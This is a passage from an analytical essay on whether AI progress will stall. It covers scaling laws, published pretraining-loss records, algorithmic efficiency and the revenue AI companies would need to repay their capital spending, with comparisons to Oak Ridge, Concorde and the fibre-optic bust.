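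But the same post also shows a way around the law. Magic's third run matched the error of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a 48th of the compute. The curve had the usual shape, but Magic had shifted it by changing the design, training procedure and data, which lowered A in the formula. At the threefold annual gain from algorithms that Epoch AI measured, a developer whose budget never grew would still get a tenfold increase in effective compute about every two years. Diminishing returns raise the compute needed for further progress when the method is fixed, so the argument again depends on the premise that the design stays the same.

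### Why smaller steps can be worth more

Customers buy finished work rather than lower error, and the amount of finished work can rise faster even as each reduction in error gets smaller. This can happen when an agent must get every step of a task right and can't recover from a mistake.

| Chance of error at each step | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 0.004% |
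| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 78% | 29% |

Each row removes half as much error as the row above it, yet the gains in success on the 500-step task are 0.7, 7 and 20 percentage points. On the shorter task, the gains have begun to shrink again by the last row. The table shows only that the value of each improvement can rise while the reduction in error shrinks, because real agents catch some of their mistakes and the error at each step of a task isn't the same as a model's loss.

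Whether they rise in practice depends on what people want done. Hao and Merrill put this into a model of a company that chooses how large a language model to train in order to make the most profit. Each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. Better models bring in more customers, and the company can charge more per token. The highest price it can charge is proportional to

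f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

where q is quality and γ describes how customers' minimum standards are spread out. At γ = −1 the price rises in step with quality. At γ = 0 the formula becomes a logarithm, so every doubling of quality adds the same amount. Above zero the price approaches a ceiling, because few customers are waiting for anything much better.

E is the amount of computing a dollar buys. In the model, the most profitable training budget grows with E at a rate that depends on γ. The figures below are upper limits, calculated from the paper's formula with scaling exponents of 0.3.

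| γ | Effect on the price of doubling a high quality | Growth in the best training budget when E doubles |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Doubles | 3.6-fold |
| −0.77 | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 0 | Adds a fixed amount | 2-fold |
| 1 | Moves it closer to a ceiling | 1.5-fold |

If γ = 0, which Hao and Merrill regard as a weak starting assumption, companies now spend more on training than is profitable. Working backwards from present spending, Hao and Merrill find that it makes sense if γ is about −0.77, meaning that customers value the next improvement almost as much as the last. This value measures how optimistic a company has to be to justify its spending, but it isn't evidence that the optimism is right. Their economic model also assumes a single seller. A company with rivals may train a bigger AI model just to keep its customers, and may be unable to charge for it.

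Even at −0.77, the company can't keep halving the error forever. If we ignore inference costs, each halving makes revenue about three times as large, because the company sells more tokens at a higher price, but it makes training cost a hundred times as much. A company that spent 1% of its revenue on training would spend about a third on the next model, and eleven or twelve times its revenue on the one after that. To continue, it would need computing to get cheaper.

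Hao and Merrill conclude that continuing current spending trends is not the most profitable course if hardware stops improving. If E and methods stay constant, so does the best budget. Their model supports Dettmers on this point, and a favourable γ does not change that.

But better use of data can substitute for better chips. In the paper's formula, a method that gets 23% more quality from the same data raises the best training budget as much as doubling E does. A method that gets more out of a model of a given size lowers the best budget, because the company can then train a smaller model. If the company runs out of data before it runs out of money, the best budget grows with the square of the available data and falls as chips get cheaper. Present spending isn't profitable in that case either.

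### Reading a limit from a test with a top score

Some writers have looked for the limits of scaling in test results. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) drew an S-shaped curve of training compute against scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The curve, anchored to two models, levelled off near 95%. On that curve, each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two percentage points. Shukla took 90% as a stand-in for AGI and concluded that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

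Test scores can't pass 100%, so every curve of this kind must flatten, even if models improve at a steady rate. If each generation makes half as many mistakes as the last, scores rise from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, and the gains shrink from ten points to two and a half.

Results from two models also aren't enough to determine an S-shaped curve, which has a height, a steepness and a midpoint. Suppose one model scores 56% and another, with ten times the compute, scores 88%. A curve with a ceiling of 95% and a curve with a ceiling of 100% can both pass through these points. After the next tenfold increase in compute, the first predicts 94% and the second 98%, so the first predicts three times as many mistakes. Shukla tried other families of curve and found that they converged at high compute, but every curve that ends at a ceiling will do that.

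One of the two anchors was Claude 4.1, which he placed at about 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic had not published that number, so the point's horizontal position was also a guess.

When scores on a test level off, that is good evidence that the test is nearly saturated. METR's time horizons have no maximum and kept doubling through 2026, though the supply of long tasks can run out. Anyone looking for a limit to AI should use a scale on which reaching that limit would look different from getting a full score. Prediction error is better for this, but it has an unknown minimum, the L₀ in the scaling law. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown minimum among the weaknesses that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted when proposing prediction error as a measure of progress.

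### What OpenAI's loss record shows

That proposal came with data that outsiders had wanted for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The figures cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%.

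overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 and GPT-4 of 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In typical probabilities, that is 37%, 40% and 47%. Reinforcement learning also improved a great deal in those years, so the lower loss doesn't deserve all the credit. Even so, nobody looking at the change from 40% to 47% would have guessed what came with it.

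*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable error shrinks by a constant percentage, so returns diminish and the yearly drop in loss should get smaller. But the drop got much larger. For the loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law, the yearly growth factor would have to rise to its seventh power, so a developer whose effective compute had doubled every year would have to multiply it by 128 each year instead.

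It is hard to believe that growth this fast is the new normal, and a LessWrong comment offers a more ordinary explanation. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used its existing computing power for several larger runs. If so, the rapid growth comes from a company catching up, and it will slow again once the backlog is gone.

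The older part of the record fits this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the pretraining of GPT-5.2 hardly better than that of GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. If Dettmers had been able to see OpenAI's figures in December 2025, he would have found a nearly flat line. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

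The flat stretch was not a physical limit, since OpenAI got past it within months on the kind of hardware that already existed, much as Fu had said developers would. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from better methods.

### How much computing the new models used

Anthropic's figures provide a partial answer. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of training compute had usually been too high. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations,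 so these models, released three years later, used at most about five times as much.

The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. At the prices Magic paid, 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $250 million to $320 million, less than the $500 million that Bengio and colleagues estimated for a frontier run.

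Kaplan's statement contradicts the premise that better models come mainly from more computing, but not the claim about GPUs. Dettmers could even cite it as a sign that scaling in the narrow sense had slowed. His conclusion still wouldn't follow, because the models improved anyway. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a real halt in hardware would eventually slow work on algorithms too.

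Estimates of the algorithmic gain vary a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, enough to increase effective compute tenfold every 15 months on a constant budget. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a much smaller gain. Patel and Han combined the public training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these come to about 1.9-fold a year. But their runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a frontier run, and left out reinforcement learning and everything that companies keep secret, so their result is probably closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

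The finding about data matters for Hao and Merrill's model, in which better use of data has the same effect as cheaper chips. If most of the gain comes from better use of data, a halt in GPU progress would weaken the case for larger budgets less than their result for stalled hardware implies.

### Capability without lower loss

Several late-2026 measurements show how much models can improve while their loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives more of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

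Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that capability among open models with the same loss rose 52% as fast as capability among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore needed no reduction in loss, though Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the closed models at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer.

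These results don't refute diminishing returns in error, but they weaken the inference from there to diminishing returns in ability, because developers had another way to improve their models while pretraining was flat. That way also has drawbacks, since longer answers cost customers more at every use, and reinforcement learning may have a scaling law as steep as pretraining's.

Dettmers predicted that scaling had one or two years left, and one has passed. Over that year, the length of tasks that agents could finish half the time grew from about five hours of human work to about a week, and OpenAI's loss fell faster than at any time on record. The one-year forecast was wrong. The two-year forecast runs until December 2027, and OpenAI's next models will test it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from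 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the pace of the years before.

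## Paying investors back and getting built

Improving models at that pace will cost a great deal of money, and many sceptics argue that AI companies can never earn it back. Even if the sceptics are right, it does not follow that the companies will stop, because people have built things that did not pay several times, for very different reasons.

### Three projects that did not pay

To make a uranium bomb, engineers need nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically the same and about 1% heavier. In one method, gaseous diffusion, engineers pump a uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. One stage can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.0043. Going from 0.7% to 90% means raising that ratio about 1,240-fold, so a plant needs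 at least

ln 1,240 / ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,660 stages

In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr told colleagues that they could not make a uranium bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory. By the end of 1945 the American government had spent about $2 billion on the bomb, more than half of it at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The diffusion plant there had nearly 3,000 stages in a building half a mile long. A second plant used magnets, and because copper was scarce, its builders borrowed over 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils. Edward Teller, who worked on the bomb, recalled Bohr remarking later that the Americans had indeed turned the country into a factory. Bohr's estimate of the effort was about right, but the government went ahead because it feared a German bomb, and it did not need the uranium to earn a return.

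Concorde's critics were right about the money too. In 1962 the British and French governments agreed to build a supersonic airliner for an estimated £150 million to £170 million. Britain wanted to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause. Development cost more than £1 billion. Airlines had taken options on over 70 aircraft, but only the two national carriers bought any, and 14 entered service. The development cost alone came to more than £70 million for each of those 14. British Airways later bought out the government's interest for about £16.5 million and made an operating profit on Concorde in most of the years that followed. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

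Private investors paid for the optical fibre that telephone companies laid around 2000. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, that is the difference between 2,000-fold and eightfold growth. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a buyer from Singapore then took a 61.5% stake for $250 million. Most of the new fibre carried nothing for years. But fibre lasts for decades, and replacing the equipment at its ends increases its capacity, so later owners put much of it to use as traffic grew.

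### How much revenue would repay the spending

Estimates of the revenue AI needs usually appear as one very large number. The calculation behind such a number has four inputs. K is the capital spent, n the number of years the equipment lasts, r the yearly return that investors require, and m the share of revenue left after running costs. The revenue needed each year is

R = (K / m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

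The second part is the formula for a mortgage payment, which repays a loan with interest in equal yearly amounts.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and network equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

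If $730 billion is split the same way, the buildings last 20 years, investors want a 10% return, and half of revenue is left after running costs, the servers have to earn $109 billion a year and the buildings $30 billion. That takes $278 billion of revenue a year.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed each year to repay 2026's spending |
|---|---|
| None | $278 billion |
| Servers last three years | $442 billion |
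| Investors want only their money back | $184 billion |
| Investors want 20% | $390 billion |
| A quarter of revenue is left after running costs | $556 billion |

Five years of spending at this level would need about $1.4 trillion a year. That is somewhat too high for AI alone, because these companies also build warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter.

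The consultancy Bain uses a shortcut with no explicit chip lifetime or required return. *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) starts from about $500 billion of investment a year to meet demand for computing by 2030. Based on how much cloud companies can sustainably invest for each dollar of revenue, it concludes that this would take $2 trillion of revenue a year, a ratio of four to one. After ten years of spending $500 billion a year, the formula above gives annual revenue of $1.3 trillion if half of revenue is left after running costs, and $2 trillion if a third is left. So Bain's ratio is plausible for a mature business, though companies in a fast-growing one normally invest ahead of their sales.

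Bain also asked where the $2 trillion might come from. It assumed that companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested the money AI saved them on sales, marketing, customer support and research, which was about 20% of those budgets. The total was still $800 billion short. The estimate covers a fixed list of uses, since all the money comes from existing budgets.

A year later the numbers had tripled. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, argues for Bain that AI will have to create new sources of growth as well as raise productivity. The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026) gives the spending behind the new figure as up to $1.5 trillion a year, again a ratio of four to one. Existing applications could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion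 in Annual Revenue by 2031*. (The article's summary describes that range as today's revenue, which is several times too high.)

J.P. Morgan Asset Management gives a much smaller figure, estimating that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. If this covers the $5 trillion or so that the bank expected the industry to invest by 2030, it looks too low. On $5 trillion, the formula gives $950 billion a year before electricity and staff costs. For $650 billion to be enough, all the equipment would have to last about 15 years and cost nothing to run.

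These totals all depend on a forecast of spending. The $6 trillion is the revenue that would justify investing $1.5 trillion a year. If revenue is falling short, companies can invest less, which lowers the revenue they need. But they cannot take back money already spent or firmly promised. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, in addition to $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations.

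### What AI companies earned in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic sell most directly to the people who use AI, and their latest results are very different. Anthropic's results come from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's come from press reports of what it told investors, collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

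| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Compared with a year earlier | Twelvefold | Almost threefold |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The adjusted margins exclude some costs, such as stock-based pay in Anthropic's case. With all costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing bought at short notice, and it also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

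OpenAI's margin had improved from −150%, but its adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar customers paid, and investors supplied the difference. Much of that money goes to cloud companies, so part of their revenue growth comes from investors in AI rather than from its users.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Annualised figures, which scale a recent month or quarter up to a full year, need even more care. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion in October.

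Sceptics and optimists sometimes use figures for the whole industry that seem to conflict. The writer Ed Zitron, in *AI Is Getting Way Too Expensive*, gives revenue of about $110 billion over twelve months and points out that OpenAI raised more than that from investors in March alone. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, give a market approaching $200 billion a year. Both rely on the research firm Exponential View, and both can be right. If revenue grows steadily and reaches g times its level of a year earlier, the current annual rate divided by the total for the past year is

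ln g / (1 − 1/g)

When g is four, this is 1.85, close to the ratio of the two figures. Zitron's figure better reflects what customers have paid, while You and Bye's better reflects what they are paying now. Zitron's comparison with OpenAI's fundraising is weaker evidence than it seems, because investors' money has to last more than one year.

Revenue would have to grow 30-fold from $200 billion to reach $6 trillion by the end of 2031, roughly doubling every year for five years. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue was more than five times what it was a year before, so their growth could fall by more than half and still be fast enough. But You and Bye note that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year, and five more doublings from $200 billion would be far outside the historical record. Five years of spending at 2026's level would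 need revenue of only $1.4 trillion, a sevenfold increase that would take just under five years at 50% annual growth.

### The sceptics' reasons

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models, expects AI companies to make thin profits even if people keep buying their products. Ma (2026) reports his argument in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*: the companies are all building much the same product, which leads to price wars, while the cost of running larger data centres stays high. Marcus also rejects the comparison with railways, because their track stayed useful after investors went bankrupt, whereas chips lose value when better ones appear.

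Events in the third quarter partly support him. OpenAI cut prices aggressively, and Anthropic's adjusted margin slipped from 19% to 15%. But a positive margin and a twelvefold rise in revenue do not yet look like an airline's results. Airlines also show that an industry can keep growing despite poor returns, since they have disappointed investors for decades and there are far more flights than there used to be.

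*Russell's Teapot*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research foundation, makes the stronger claim that no AI company has a feasible path to profitability. It argues that flat subscriptions do not cover the cost of heavy users, that Chinese competitors prevent the companies from raising prices, and that charging by the token would drive customers away because they cannot tell in advance what a task will cost. The difficulty is real, but Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 is hard to reconcile with "no feasible path", even though the profit did not last.

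INET also calculates that, across the whole American economy, AI will add $2.9 trillion to output between 2025 and 2035, against $4.5 trillion of investment, both in 2017 dollars. The investment figure may well be too low, since ten years of spending at the four big companies' 2026 rate would exceed it even after inflation, and correcting it would strengthen the argument. The $2.9 trillion figure is weaker. It comes from a projection of modest productivity gains, and INET defends such projections partly by noting that two-thirds of American occupations make little or no use of AI today. That defense assumes AI's uses will hardly grow in ten years. The figure also leaves out the value of AI to customers in other countries, who help pay for the investment.

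When AI companies began charging businesses by the token, some bills were enormous, and Uber, Tesla, Meta and Microsoft capped their employees' use. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, argues that making a tool faster or smarter cannot fix the problem if the tool costs more than it is worth. But under the break-even condition it can, because a smarter tool raises the value of each use and a more efficient one lowers its cost. Meta expects to make its own models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, though that is the company's hope. Cheaper tokens alone may not raise total spending, because the measured response of demand to price is weak.

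Dayen also saw Meta's plan to rent out computing as a possible first sign of overcapacity. Evidence from the autumn instead points towards a shortage. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief saying that demand still exceeds supply, and Anthropic was paying extra for computing at short notice. A shortage in 2026 doesn't rule out a glut in 2028, when the data centres companies are ordering now will be running.

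If a glut comes, it matters what remains afterwards. L. Randall Wray, an economist at the Levy Economics Institute, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the dot-com bust left useful infrastructure but predicts that the AI bubble will leave "waste and destruction". Chips do age much faster than optical fibre. But an H100 in a server uses about ten cents' worth of electricity an hour, including cooling, and in 2025 it rented for roughly $2. Someone who bought it from a bankrupt owner could keep running it until newer chips did the same work for around a twentieth of that rent. The buyer might replace it sooner where power is scarce, since a new chip does more work with the same electricity. The buildings and power connections, which make up about a third of Google's spending, would still be useful then.

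### Lost money, slower spending, stalled models

People who predict an AI bust often conflate the forecasts that investors will lose money, that spending will stop growing, and that models will stop improving. The evidence is strongest for investor losses, which a reader could reasonably think are more likely than not, given how much growth the planned spending requires.

Losses would probably slow spending, because AI companies depend on private money. Telephone companies cut investment sharply after the fibre bust. The four big technology companies have so far paid for much of the build-out from their own earnings, but by Fitzgerald's count, the cash they had left after investment fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of some $270 billion. That increase is more than four times the cash they had left, so they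 will need much higher earnings or heavy borrowing. Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan now expects $5.5 trillion of AI investment through 2030, with $4.1 trillion of debt financing. Lenders can withdraw funding faster than a company's own managers can, and shareholders are already nervous. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $500 billion of market value in a day in October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

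Investors had not withdrawn by November. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. But such funding can disappear quickly, and nobody backs AI the way the American government backed Oak Ridge. OpenAI floated the idea of a government guarantee for data-centre loans and backtracked after an outcry. Bain judged that even $500 billion a year would far exceed any subsidy people had imagined. A government that considered AI vital to its defence could still afford to keep a few developers going, since a frontier training run costs about $500 million, less than a thousandth of the four companies' spending in 2026.

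Slower spending would slow the growth of compute, as the *International AI Safety Report* warns, but it is much weaker evidence that progress would stop. As a rough calculation, suppose budgets stopped growing, a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Effective compute would then grow about fourfold a year, compared with nearly elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and a tenfold gain would take 19 months instead of 12. With fewer chips for experiments, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. If they improved 1.9-fold a year, the low estimate by Patel and Han, the tenfold gain would take 28 months.

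A cut in the level of spending sets developers back less than it appears to. If their computing were halved and effective compute then grew fourfold a year, they would lose about six months.

If a reader gives a 60% chance that investors as a whole lose money, a 60% chance that spending then stops growing for several years, and a 10% chance that capabilities then stop improving as a result, the chance of all three is under 4%. These figures are judgements, and a reader who expects algorithms to stall without more computing should raise the last one. Concorde is the best precedent for a higher figure. Its fares covered the cost of flying aircraft that taxpayers had already paid for, but nobody could see how fares would repay the cost of developing a successor, so the technology stopped there. AI companies are in a better position if customers keep paying enough to cover the cost of developing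 the next model, as Anthropic's adjusted figures suggest they nearly do.

A stall in AI progress would be better evidence of investor losses than investor losses would be of a stall. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving, revenue would keep growing for a while as more people adopted what already exists, but that reaching $6 trillion would be very hard. Marcus and INET expect losses partly for this kind of reason. Marcus says more computing has not fixed the models' errors, and INET says scaling language models has reached a dead end. Because their prediction of a bust rests on a prediction about the technology, using the bust as evidence that models will stop improving would be circular.
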